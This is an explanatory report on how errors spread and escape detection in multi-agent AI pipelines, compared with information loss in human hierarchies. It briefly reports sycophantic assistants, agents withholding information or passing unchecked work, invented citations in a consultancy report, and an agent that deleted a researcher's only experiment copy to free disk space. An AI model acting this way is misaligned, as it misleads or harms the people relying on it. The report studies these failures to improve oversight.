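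In the book summaries, VeriTrail traced 20% of the errors to the first step, 47% to the second and 32% to the last. For the five-step news answers, the shares were 15%, 9%, 41%, 13% and 22%. These figures come from few claims, on average 24 for books and 32 for news in each version of the tool, and exclude errors that disappeared before the end. Even so, they suggest that a gate after the first step could not have caught most of the errors that reached readers.

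Suppose a checker finds 72% of errors in the output where they first appear, 60% one handoff later and 53% two handoffs later, as the GPT-4o judge did. The table gives a rough estimate of the share of all errors that a single check would then find in a three-step pipeline.

| Position of the check | All errors arise at step 1 | Errors arise as in the book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 72% | 14% |
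| After step 2 | 60% | 46% |
| After step 3 | 53% | 62% |

The best position for a human check reverses, even though each error still becomes harder to detect with every handoff. The numbers combine two very different tasks, so only the direction of the result means much. They also don't include the work other agents may have to redo when an error is found late.

Singh and Pawar's claim still holds in part: a wrong number is easiest to catch before an agent calculates with it or turns it into prose, and correcting it then can remove most errors of this kind. The bank should therefore compare the figures on the summarizer's page with the filing before the analyst starts. It should likewise check the analyst's calculations before the writer starts, because the first check can't catch mistakes the analyst introduces, such as a wrong growth rate.

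### Evidence outside finance

The book and news experiments also show that a late check can work. VeriTrail runs after the pipeline has finished. At its most sensitive setting, it caught 86.5% of the unsupported claims in the book summaries and 89.8% in the news answers, but 56% of its warnings for books and 45% for news were false alarms. At a stricter setting, it caught 71% of unsupported claims for books and 56% for news, and false alarms fell to 24% and 15% of warnings.

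By contrast, GPT-4.1 Mini caught only 18% of the unsupported claims in the book summaries, although it received the complete books. Both checks came at the end, so the difference comes from the method. Unlike the bank's loan officer, VeriTrail could read every intermediate text as well as the source.

Access to the original material also made a large difference in mathematics. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong step and a wrong answer at the first stage of a four-stage pipeline, then ran it on 120 word problems. When each stage saw only the previous stage's output, three of the four models kept 23% to 37% of their normal accuracy. The fourth was so weak that the fault had no clear effect.

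With an inspector agent added to the pipeline, accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector could see the original problem than when it could not. On two of the models, an inspector that could not see the problem didn't change whether any answer was correct. On the other two, adding this inspector to a healthy pipeline lowered accuracy by 19 and 13 points. An extra reviewer that sees only the previous agent's text can therefore fail to help or even introduce errors.

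Bu and colleagues also gave the original problem to the stage immediately after the fault. With their main model, the pipeline then kept 76% of its normal accuracy, up from 37%, and used about 60 extra tokens per problem. Giving the problem to the remaining stages as well brought no further gain. This fits the advice to act early, but they didn't test whether giving the problem only to a later stage would have worked equally well.

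Errors can pass from agent to agent without changing form. In the chains that wrote about subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, Jamshidi and colleagues classified 21.3% of claim transitions as errors that stayed much the same and only 1.6% as transformed. Each agent in those chains rewrote an answer to the same question. At the bank, every agent produces a different kind of document, so a wrong figure has many more chances to change form.

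Detection is harder to measure when facts have no exact value to match. Yu and colleagues tested possible judges for their experiments by having GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 score how much inserted errors had changed agents' outputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two models reached 0.93 for factual errors but 0.75 for hallucinations, and they were less consistent about whether a text was faithful to its source. Published detection rates for vague claims may therefore depend heavily on which model is the judge.

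Language models have more trouble verifying numerical claims than other claims, according to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a fact-checking competition. A simple program can match "$4.0 million" with a filing, but checking a claim such as "costs rose 18%" requires combining two figures. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that a leading collection of tests for claim checkers contains few tasks that require combining sentences or reasoning about numbers. A checker could therefore score well on those tests and still be poor at checking the analyst's work.

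### Errors that enter later

Few experiments insert errors at different points in a task, and most of those study a single model working alone. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) disturbed tool-using agents early, midway or late in a task, and reports that midway disturbances did the most harm to most of the models. One suggested explanation is that agents are cautious at first and have few choices left at the end, but act more readily in the middle on what they have accumulated.

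*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) describes a similar test on school mathematics, with errors inserted into the written reasoning of a small Qwen model. A wrong number in the last of four steps cut accuracy by 52%, compared with 15% in the second step. The paper suggests that the model becomes more committed to its reasoning as it nears the answer. A simpler explanation is that the model has no later step in which to correct the mistake.

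Both tests measured how much damage an error did, not whether a checker would have noticed it. A late error could be easy to detect and still do great harm if nobody checks for it. If the bank's writer changes "can repay $1 million" to "can repay $2 million", the mistake is still a plain number that anyone could compare with the analysis. But the gates before the writer have already run, and the recommendation goes straight to the loan officer.

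## How human organizations filter information on its way up

If people instead of agents prepared the bank's loan decisions, they would also lose information between the filing and the loan officer, because their capacity to pass it on is limited and because some may have a motive to withhold it. A junior employee who reads 60 pages about the furniture maker and may send up only one has to leave out nearly everything, however careful and honest they are. An employee who brought in the furniture maker as a client, hopes for a promotion or distrusts the manager may leave out the fall in revenue on purpose.

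The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A longer page gives the careful employee room for the revenue figure but does little about someone who would rather not mention it. Because AI agents have limited capacity but no careers to protect, the distinction also affects how much of the research on organizations applies to them.

Condensing can do a lot of damage by itself. Suppose three levels of staff each keep a third of what they receive. The loan officer gets about 4% of the original (1/27), or roughly two of the 60 pages. That may be enough if everyone picks the right third. But if each level has a 90% chance of recognizing that the fall in revenue matters, the loan officer hears about it only 73% of the time (0.9³). The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) cites the economist Anthony Downs's warning that when many officials each condense a message before passing it on, the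 result will be very different from the original.

Downs's own theory is mostly about motive, though. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) assumes that officials look after their own interests at least part of the time. "Climbers" want more power, income and prestige, while "conservers" want to keep what they have, so they resist change. Other officials are loyal to a policy, an organization or the country, but even they want influence. A climber might hide a failure, and a conserver might hide news that could lead to a reorganization.

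Downs argued that in many common situations these distortions add up from level to level instead of canceling out. The people at the top may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Limited capacity alone does not explain why bad news would be dropped more often than good news of equal importance and length, so a consistent tilt toward good news points to another cause.

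### Loss at every rank

Gordon Tullock, another economist, spent nine years in the US Foreign Service before writing about bureaucracy in 1965. According to Econlib, he called the problem "whispering down the lane" and thought that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. Strictly, the accurate part of the message shrinks exponentially, as in the pⁿ formula for pipelines, while the error grows by slightly less with each person added.

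Oliver Williamson turned this idea into a theory of how large a firm can become. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), he defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. Reports get less accurate on the way up and instructions on the way down, so the top manager loses some control with each extra level. Williamson based this argument partly on Bartlett's experiments with retold stories. He thought the loss would happen even if everyone shared the same goals, and that conflicting goals would make it worse.

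A firm with n levels has n − 1 links between the top manager and the production workers. If α is the same at every link, the top manager's control over production is α^(n−1). If each manager has s subordinates, the firm's profit is roughly

(P − r)(αs)^(n−1) − w₀sⁿ/(s − β)

Here P is the price of a unit of output, r is the cost per unit of materials and other non-wage inputs, w₀ is a production worker's wage, and each level earns β times as much as the one below. The first part is income from useful work, and the second is the wage bill. An extra level multiplies the wage bill by s but useful output only by αs, so wages must eventually exceed income.

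Suppose each manager has five subordinates, β is 1.5, and a fully effective worker's output brings in 2.5 times the worker's wage after other costs. If α is 90%, profit peaks at six levels and 3,125 production workers, and a seventh level would make the firm lose money. Lowering α to 80% moves the peak to three levels and 25 production workers. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Williamson thought small losses per level could limit a firm's size.

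The formula assumes that nobody repairs an earlier loss. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, defend this assumption. They reject Marris and Mueller's rival model, in which monitoring can reduce errors, on the grounds that a copy can never be more faithful than the original. This seems too quick, because the argument, like the data processing inequality, holds only if the next level has no other source for the fact. A credit director, for example, can phone the company.

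Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated one boss and one worker over time. A boss with a slightly wrong picture asks slightly wrong questions, gets a less useful report, and then asks worse questions. In eight of ten runs, each lasting 100 decision periods, control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. An earlier version of the model produced no collapse. The collapse appeared only after they assumed that poor questions lead to disproportionately poor answers, so the simulation shows only that such a spiral is possible.

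The bank's one-way pipeline can't spiral like this, but an orchestrator that sends its subagents one follow-up question after another might.

### Ambition, trust and bad news

Williamson's model does little to explain which facts disappear. In the 1960s, researchers began to address this by studying motives. In 1962 William Read asked managers in three American companies which of their problems were the most difficult, and asked their superiors the same question about the managers' problems. He treated agreement between the two as a sign that the manager had communicated accurately. The more a manager wanted a promotion, the less the two tended to agree, though this tendency was weaker among managers who trusted their superiors.

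In 1974, Karlene Roberts and Charles O'Reilly used questionnaires to study how trust, ambition and the superior's influence affect upward communication, and trust appeared to matter most. In three role-playing experiments published the same year, they varied whether messages went up, down or sideways and how much the sender trusted the recipient. Both affected what people passed on. Using laboratory and field evidence, O'Reilly found in 1978 that people suppressed more information when they distrusted the recipient, especially information that reflected badly on themselves.

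These studies suggest that motive matters, but each has a weakness. Ambitious managers may have jobs whose problems are harder for a superior to understand, and the role-play participants had no real job to lose.

Psychologists call the reluctance to deliver unwelcome news the "MUM effect", short for keeping mum about undesirable messages. Even so, organizations don't necessarily pass on bad news less than other information. In Kato, Numagami and colleagues' *Types of Upward Communication and Organizational Characteristics in Japanese Firms* (2013), middle managers in 137 business units estimated how much information reached their unit's head. On average, they thought the head received 51% of what they themselves knew about the unit's strategic direction, and knew 73% of the bad news a head should know.

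Strategic information and bad news also depended on different factors. Heads of units with more levels received less strategic information (a correlation of −0.49), but the relationship with bad news was weak and not statistically significant (−0.16). Heads who were willing to listen received more strategic information but not significantly more bad news, once the researchers accounted for other factors. Heads with a lot of influence received more bad news, as did heads of units where managers closely followed a formal plan.

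The managers were guessing what their superiors knew, and they couldn't count problems they had never heard about. The study also can't show what caused what. Still, it suggests that a friendly atmosphere may not be enough to get people to report bad news, and that formally requiring them to report it might work better.

Bad news can also reach a manager and have no effect. Tourish and Robson (2006), in *Sensemaking and distortion of critical upward communication in organizations*, argue that staff hold back criticism and managers disregard much of what they do receive. If so, a survey of the bad news that reaches the top will overstate its influence there.

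Downs's remedy was to give top officials several channels for the same information, and ways to bypass the levels in between. The extra channels let officials check how much the official one distorts, though they look wasteful. Kato and colleagues found that less information of both kinds reached the head in units where middle managers knew more senior people. This does not necessarily contradict Downs, because knowing many senior people is not the same as having a second channel set up to check the first.

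### Whether extra ranks keep ideas from the top

Economists and psychologists have made opposite predictions about how extra ranks affect what managers forward to their superiors. In 1986 Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz argued that managers can forward more doubtful proposals when they expect their superiors to recheck them. Psychologists expect managers to forward fewer, because extra ranks add people who might criticize them and reduce their influence over the outcome.

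*Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) compared these predictions using 9,765 ideas that employees of a European consumer goods company submitted. A middle manager judged whether each idea was relevant to the local business, the wider company, both or neither. Ideas with wider relevance went to a superior, while the manager and local colleagues could pursue local ones.

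Managers in divisions with more hierarchy passed fewer ideas up. Reitzig and Maciejovsky estimate that adding one manager at the second-highest level would reduce that number by about 10%. Hierarchy had no visible effect on how many ideas managers judged to be locally relevant, which makes it less likely that managers in those divisions simply had stricter standards.

But the data came from only three main divisions, and the researchers measured hierarchy by division, so all managers in a division had the same value. Almost any other difference between the divisions could have produced the same pattern. The estimate is also about suggestions for products and processes, which people may treat quite differently from warnings.

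Reitzig and Maciejovsky then had 60 students play middle managers. In each round the students saw ten ideas, five of them good, and could find out the exact quality of six. They decided which ideas to send to a superior, who could check only two. Half of the hierarchies had a second superior above the first.

| Cost to the student | Effect of a second superior on the number of ideas sent up |
|---|---|
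| None beyond checking | About 0.1 more (not significant) |
| A penalty for each bad idea sent up | About 0.1 fewer |
| A fee for every idea sent up, good or bad | About 2 fewer |

The penalty represented fear of criticism, and the fee represented the trouble of answering questions about a proposal the manager no longer controls. Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that this sense of lost control matters far more than fear. But the comparison depends heavily on the amounts they chose. Students could avoid the 400-unit penalty by sending up only ideas that had passed a check, but they had to pay the 200-unit fee on every idea.

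The experimenters also set the payments so that students who paid the fee would earn more by sending up fewer ideas when there were two superiors. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to such costs, but not that real managers face costs of this size.

### When a bare recommendation helps

Passing on less detail isn't always worse. Suppose that half of the bank's applicants can repay, and that two junior analysts each judge correctly whether an applicant can repay two-thirds of the time. A manager and a credit director also form their own opinions, and each is right 70% of the time. All four make their mistakes independently.

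If the manager sees that both juniors said yes, the odds are 4 to 1 that the applicant can repay. The manager's own doubts are worth only 7 to 3, so it makes sense to go along with the juniors. The director then learns nothing from the manager's approval, and has the same reason to go along. Economists call this an information cascade. (Deferring too readily to a computer's recommendation is a related problem, known as automation bias.)

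If the juniors instead send up one joint recommendation and toss a coin when they disagree, a yes is worth only 2 to 1, so the manager's own opinion outweighs it. The director therefore learns something new from the manager's verdict, and can side with the majority of the juniors' recommendation, the manager's verdict and the director's own opinion.

| What the juniors pass on | Manager is right | Director is right |
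|---|---|---|
| Both opinions | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| One joint recommendation | 70.0% | 77.0% |

Hiding the details makes the manager noticeably less accurate and the director slightly more accurate. If the manager instead wrote down an opinion before reading the two juniors' opinions, the director would again be right 77% of the time, and the manager could still use everything the juniors knew. The example therefore supports recording independent opinions more than it supports withholding detail.

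It also works only if the higher levels have information of their own. The bank's analyst and writer agents have none, so a less detailed recommendation would leave them with less to work from.

### The source called Curveball

The US assessment of Iraq's biological weapons before the 2003 war shows how capacity and motive can combine. An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball", who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Nobody found any such laboratories after the invasion, and in 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made the story up.

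| Stage | What it had | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| German intelligence | Interviews with Curveball | Reports of the interviews, but no direct access to him |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | The German reports | Almost 100 reports, without having verified the source |
| US intelligence estimate, December 2000 | Those reports | New information "suggests" that Iraq has expanded its program |
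| US intelligence estimate, October 2002 | Curveball's reports and a few others that seemed to agree | Iraq "has mobile facilities" for producing biological agents |
| Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, February 2003 | The estimate and CIA briefings | The US has "firsthand descriptions" of weapons factories on wheels |

The wording had changed from "suggests" to "has", although nobody had confirmed the central story in the meantime. Powell, the secretary of state, was right to call the descriptions firsthand in the sense that Curveball claimed to have seen the laboratories. But listeners could not tell from that phrase that American intelligence officers had never questioned him themselves.

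The analysts also had little to compare his story with. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* reported that the CIA had no human source of its own on these weapons in Iraq after UN inspectors left in 1998. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled another source, who seemed to support Curveball, a fabricator in May 2002. His report stayed in circulation because the warning didn't reach everyone using it. The agent that kept granting Alice's requests had a similar problem, because the memory that recorded her promotion was never updated with her demotion.

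In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee published its review of the prewar intelligence on Iraq. It found that the main judgments of the October 2002 estimate overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). In "a few significant instances", the committee also found "layering", which means building assessments on earlier judgments "without carrying forward the uncertainties" (reproduced in OnTheIssues), but it did not attribute every failure to this.

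A hypothetical example shows how much layering can inflate confidence. Suppose analysts think there is a 60% chance that a source is truthful. If he is, they see an 80% chance that the laboratories are working, and if they are working, an 80% chance that the country has weapons ready to use. The chance that all three are true is 38% (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8), but an analyst who takes the first two judgments as settled would report 80%. The country could have weapons even if the source is lying or the laboratories are not working, so 38% is not the full probability, but the source's story supports far less confidence than 80%.

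All of this could have happened even if only Curveball lied. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, points out that the Senate report offers no evidence that political influence shaped the analysis. That counts against the simplest explanation of motive, that analysts wrote what the White House wanted.

But motives can be less direct. The committee also concluded that managers did not encourage analysts to question their assumptions or fully consider alternatives. Shortly before Powell's speech, the one American official who had met Curveball expressed doubts about using him. A CIA colleague replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. An official who believes that a warning can't change the outcome has little reason to pass it on, like the students who had to pay a fee for every idea.

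The change in public statements is easier to separate from the analysts' work. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) criticized officials for dropping caveats, probabilities and expressions of uncertainty that were in the intelligence assessments. Better analysis could not have prevented this, because the omissions came at the last step. At the bank, the loan officer would still not see the uncertainty if the summarizer and analyst kept "may have fallen" but the writer removed it.

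### What carries over to AI agents

Condensation carries over to agent pipelines almost unchanged, since the bank's summarizer has to choose what fits on a page, as a junior employee would. Williamson's limit on firm size is less likely to carry over. In his model, each extra level adds to the wage bill until the firm can't afford another. An extra agent may cost a few cents per application, so cost alone might not stop the bank from adding stages.

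Layering could also happen at the bank, especially if its agents can search old recommendations. Suppose the furniture maker asks for a second loan next year, and the retriever finds last year's recommendation, with its conclusion that the company's finances are sound. The summarizer may treat this conclusion as new support, although it comes from the same unaudited filing. The new recommendation would then seem to have two sources. To prevent this, the bank could exclude its own recommendations from the search or label them clearly as conclusions.

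The summarizer can't be promoted and has no history with the analyst that could lead to distrust. The findings of Read, Roberts and O'Reilly therefore give no direct reason to expect the summarizer to hide a fall in revenue.

Training may have a similar effect, though. AI companies train their models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants tended to adjust their answers to the user's stated views. It also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

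In both examples, a person's wishes were visible in the conversation. An agent that writes for another agent may have no such cue, so the summarizer could be less prone to this than the writer, which addresses a loan officer. The bank might also supply a cue by accident, since a prompt to "help local businesses grow" could have an effect similar to that of a manager who is known to like approvals.

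In Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay experiment, anxious posts mostly turned hopeful only in the final rewrite for a human reader. This fits the idea that the last stage is the riskiest, but it is only indirect evidence. The posts were about changing jobs, where a comforting tone may be appropriate, and a hopeful rewrite can keep all the facts. A loan recommendation has a different purpose, and the writer's instructions could ask for a neutral tone.

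The bank could test its own agents fairly easily by taking filings in which revenue fell, making copies in which revenue rose by the same percentage, and counting how often each change is missing from the summary. If rises and falls are left out equally often, lack of space is the more likely cause, and a longer page should help. If falls are left out more often, the summarizer is biased toward good news, and a longer page may be less useful than a required field for anything that got worse since last year.

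A second version of the test could add a sentence to the prompt saying that the branch hopes to approve the loan. If more summaries then left out the fall, the agent would be responding to what the reader wants. With about 200 summaries in each group, the bank would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between omission rates of 10% and 20%. It should test the writer separately, using analyses that clearly mention the fall, because a summarizer's reliability in reporting bad news is little evidence of how the writer will present it to a person.

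## What failure reports from agent systems show

The bank can also learn from other agent systems' failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,642 traces from seven open-source systems and sorts the failures into 14 types, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

### The 14 types in MAST

Six experts first read 150 traces and derived the failure types from what they saw instead of starting with a list, which took each of them more than 20 hours. Three annotators then labeled small batches of traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model labeled the full collection. In a test against human labels, o1 found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had also marked 83%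 of the failures it reported.

| Group | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Breaking a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
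| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (24%) | Verifying incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Verifying partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

A single run can contain several failures, but the percentages add up to about 100, so they must be shares of all recorded failures, not of runs.

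In one example of withheld information, an agent that operated a phone app had information about the required username format but didn't pass it to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and its logins kept failing. Withheld information and ignored input together make up less than 3% of the failures.

That figure is probably too low because omissions are hard to spot in very long traces. Cemri and colleagues also warn that a missing fact can look the same whether an agent withheld it, ignored it or lost it from its history. The orchestrator in *AppSci-Bench* withheld needed details in about a tenth of builds, though this is a share of builds, not of failures.

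Incomplete verification is easier to recognize. In one run, agents reviewed a chess program and passed it because the code compiled, but nobody had tested whether it followed the rules of chess. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a sequential pipeline, where the later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

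Cemri and colleagues modified ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, by adding a check against the task's overall goal. Its success rate rose by 15.6% with the same underlying model. This suggests that a better model isn't the only remedy, though the test had only 30 programs, so the gain is at most about five programs.

### What the percentages leave open

Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the system. The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these are not current failure rates. The systems also took different tests, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Roughly four in five of the 1,642 traces come from just three systems, two that imitate software companies and one that solves math problems.

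MAST also fits some designs better than others. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations require a shared process, so they don't arise between agents with separate contexts. These types account for 21% of the recorded failures. The bank's agents don't share a workspace, so the other types may matter more, though the retriever could still repeat its own searches.

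Many problems fall outside MAST. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) mapped failures reported on GitHub to MAST and found no counterpart for 63% of them. A closer reading of 50 failures put the share at 78%, but the two methods disagreed on 14 of the 50, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Nobody seems to have rerun the same systems with current models, but two 2026 studies compare failed runs with successful ones, which helps separate harmful failures from common ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST types to agents on newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Repeated steps, the most common type in MAST, appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so they may do fairly little harm.

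Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed and 500 successful debates among open-weight models. Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups (35%), but failures to recover from an error appeared in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones.

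The recovery result is partly true by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover from some error. The equal rates of reasoning errors are more informative. They suggest that the bank can't judge a pipeline just by counting its agents' mistakes, because runs that produce good recommendations may contain almost as many as runs that produce bad ones. Unlike a one-way pipeline, though, a debate gives agents several chances to correct one another.

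### Earliest, decisive and visible errors

MAST describes what went wrong in a run but not where the trouble started. Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the decisive error is the earliest one.

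The decisive error need not be the earliest error or the place where anyone first notices a problem. Suppose the following happens at the bank:

- The summarizer misspells the name of the hotel chain. This is the earliest error, but correcting it wouldn't change the recommendation.
- The analyst mistakes last year's revenue for this year's and concludes that the furniture maker can repay $2 million. This is the decisive error.
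- The writer recommends the loan, and the loan officer notices that the yearly repayments would exceed the company's profit. This is the first visible symptom.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that began after a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and used the film below it instead. At step 19, the system answered that the rankings shared five films, but the correct number was six. The table was correct and the error entered at step 16, though a person who looked only at the answer might blame the search.

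Researchers define a "decisive step" in different ways. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) defines it as the step where the failure becomes unrecoverable. By that definition, which step is decisive depends on what later agents can see. An omission by the bank's summarizer is decisive immediately, but it might not be if the analyst could open the filing.

Whether a mistake counts as decisive also depends on what happens after the imagined correction. Suppose the summarizer leaves out the fall in revenue and the writer separately doubles the loan amount. If the other agents carry on after the correction, fixing either mistake alone still leaves a bad recommendation, so neither is decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that later actions are correct too. Taken literally, that assumption would make almost any first mistake decisive, even the misspelled name. In practice, their annotators looked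 for the most serious mistake.

Some failures may have no single step that caused them. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs by agents doing programming, computer tasks and science. In about 43% of the failed runs, they found no turning point, and the failure built up gradually.

### How well models find the responsible step

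Zhang and colleagues assembled Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs, each labeled with the agent and step that caused the failure. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labeling, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. Finding the cause by hand is slow, and even experts sometimes disagree about it.

GPT-4o did much worse. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. Its best accuracy at finding the exact step was 14.2%, when it read the log one step at a time. Random guessing would have scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so GPT-4o was well above chance at naming the agent but barely above it at finding the step. On the longest logs, its accuracy at finding the step fell close to zero.

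Newer methods are much better. DeFA first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their content came from and what it affected, and asks a model which correction would have saved the run. The table compares its results with those from two other sets of failures. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) labeled 443 runs that ended in plausible but wrong answers, and Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in each failed run.

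| Test | Best method or model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026 | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (inserted errors), 2026 | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| AgentHallu, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 41.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, programming, 2026 | Best of six models | – | 26.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, computer tasks, 2026 | Best of six models | – | 32.3% |

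The 52.7% is probably a better guide for the bank than the 80.3%, because the bank's failures would arise naturally. Researchers built Who&When Pro by taking successful runs and inserting an error that made each one fail. This gives clear labels, but the insertion can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that, in one part of the test, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. A rule that always picked the last step with reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning said, was therefore almost perfect.

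Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the reasoning continued past the error. Models without that training barely used the cue, so the cue probably doesn't explain DeFA's score. The gap between 80.3% and 52.7% may instead partly reflect Who&When's labels, since no method can reliably match labels that the experts were unsure about.

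AgentHallu may make models look worse than they are. Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four models gave identical verdicts, which probably took out many easy cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the four. The results also vary a lot by type of error. Gemini found the right step for 64.4% of reasoning errors and 45.1% of retrieval errors, but only 14.6% of errors in using tools. (The 11.6% that Liu and colleagues highlight for tools is an average over five commercial models.)

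A person willing to read a few neighboring steps may not need an elaborate method to find the error. With GLM-5.2, DeFA came within three steps of the labeled error in 71.7% of the Who&When runs, while giving the same model the whole log did so in 68.5%. This measure makes both methods look better than they are, because many of the runs have ten steps or fewer, and three steps either way covers much of a log that short.

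Imperfect attribution may also be more useful over many failures than for one. In the part of Who&When that uses one fixed team of agents, all of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures. A bank that collected 50 bad recommendations could use such a method to decide which agent to examine first. It should still check some of the results by hand, since a model biased toward attributing failures to analysts would carry that bias into all 50 cases.

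### A government report with invented sources

Failures in everyday commercial use are much harder to trace. Cemri and colleagues looked at Manus, a commercial agent, but couldn't include it because they lacked full traces. What the public learns therefore depends heavily on what companies disclose after a failure.

One fairly well documented case is a 2025 report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government about an IT system that enforces welfare rules. Newsday (2025) reported that the document contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and cited academic papers that don't exist. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the 440,000 Australian dollars it had received.

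In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said its staff used AI tools at two points late in the work to prepare the text for publication. Staff gave one tool a prepared summary of a court case and asked it to summarize the case further. They also entered a complete list of sources and draft citations, and asked for finished citations in the right style. Staff then reviewed the results, correcting some errors but missing others.

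The final report was dated July 4. The first visible sign of errors came seven weeks later, from outside both Deloitte and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. On August 22, a journalist asked Deloitte about four academic sources that appeared to be wrong. The journalist had heard about the errors from a welfare academic, according to emails the department released.

Deloitte confirmed that the AI tools had produced the faulty citations. If the source list was complete, any invented work should have been missing from it, so comparing the footnotes with the list would have exposed the problem. The cause of the invented quotation is less clear. The input Deloitte described was a summary, not the judgment itself, so the error could have entered when a tool summarized that summary, but Deloitte's letter didn't identify the step.

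In this case, unlike in the bank's pipeline, people moved the text from one step to the next. The account also comes from Deloitte, which had an interest in presenting AI's role as small.

### Failures that nobody reports

An expert could recognize the invented works because they were attributed to real academics in a small field. A footnote citing a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support would have been harder to notice. The Deloitte case also doesn't show how often similar reports turn out well, because nobody has published a count of all the reports written with the same tools.

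Failed runs often look normal. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without an error message. In 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-task runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct on its own.

A run can pass its test and still do damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a piece of software and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished the software, so the run passed its test, and a collection of failed runs would have left it out.

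This means complaints could lead the bank to blame the wrong agent. Suppose that in 10,000 applications the summarizer omits something important 200 times, and the writer makes 40 obvious mistakes, such as a wrong loan amount. Also suppose that loan officers notice 5% of the omissions and 75% of the obvious mistakes.

| Agent | Errors | Errors noticed | Share of all errors | Share of reported errors |
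|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | 200 | 10 | 83% | 25% |
| Writer | 40 | 30 | 17% | 75% |

Even a perfect attribution method would trace 30 of the 40 reported errors to the writer, so the bank would fix the wrong agent first. To find the omissions, the bank would have to compare some summaries with their filings even when nobody had complained. If 2% of applications had omissions, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

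## Independent checks and access to the source

To catch omissions before anyone complains, the bank could add a reviewer agent that checks every summary. A second check helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. If two checks each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% of errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same errors, 20% still get past both.

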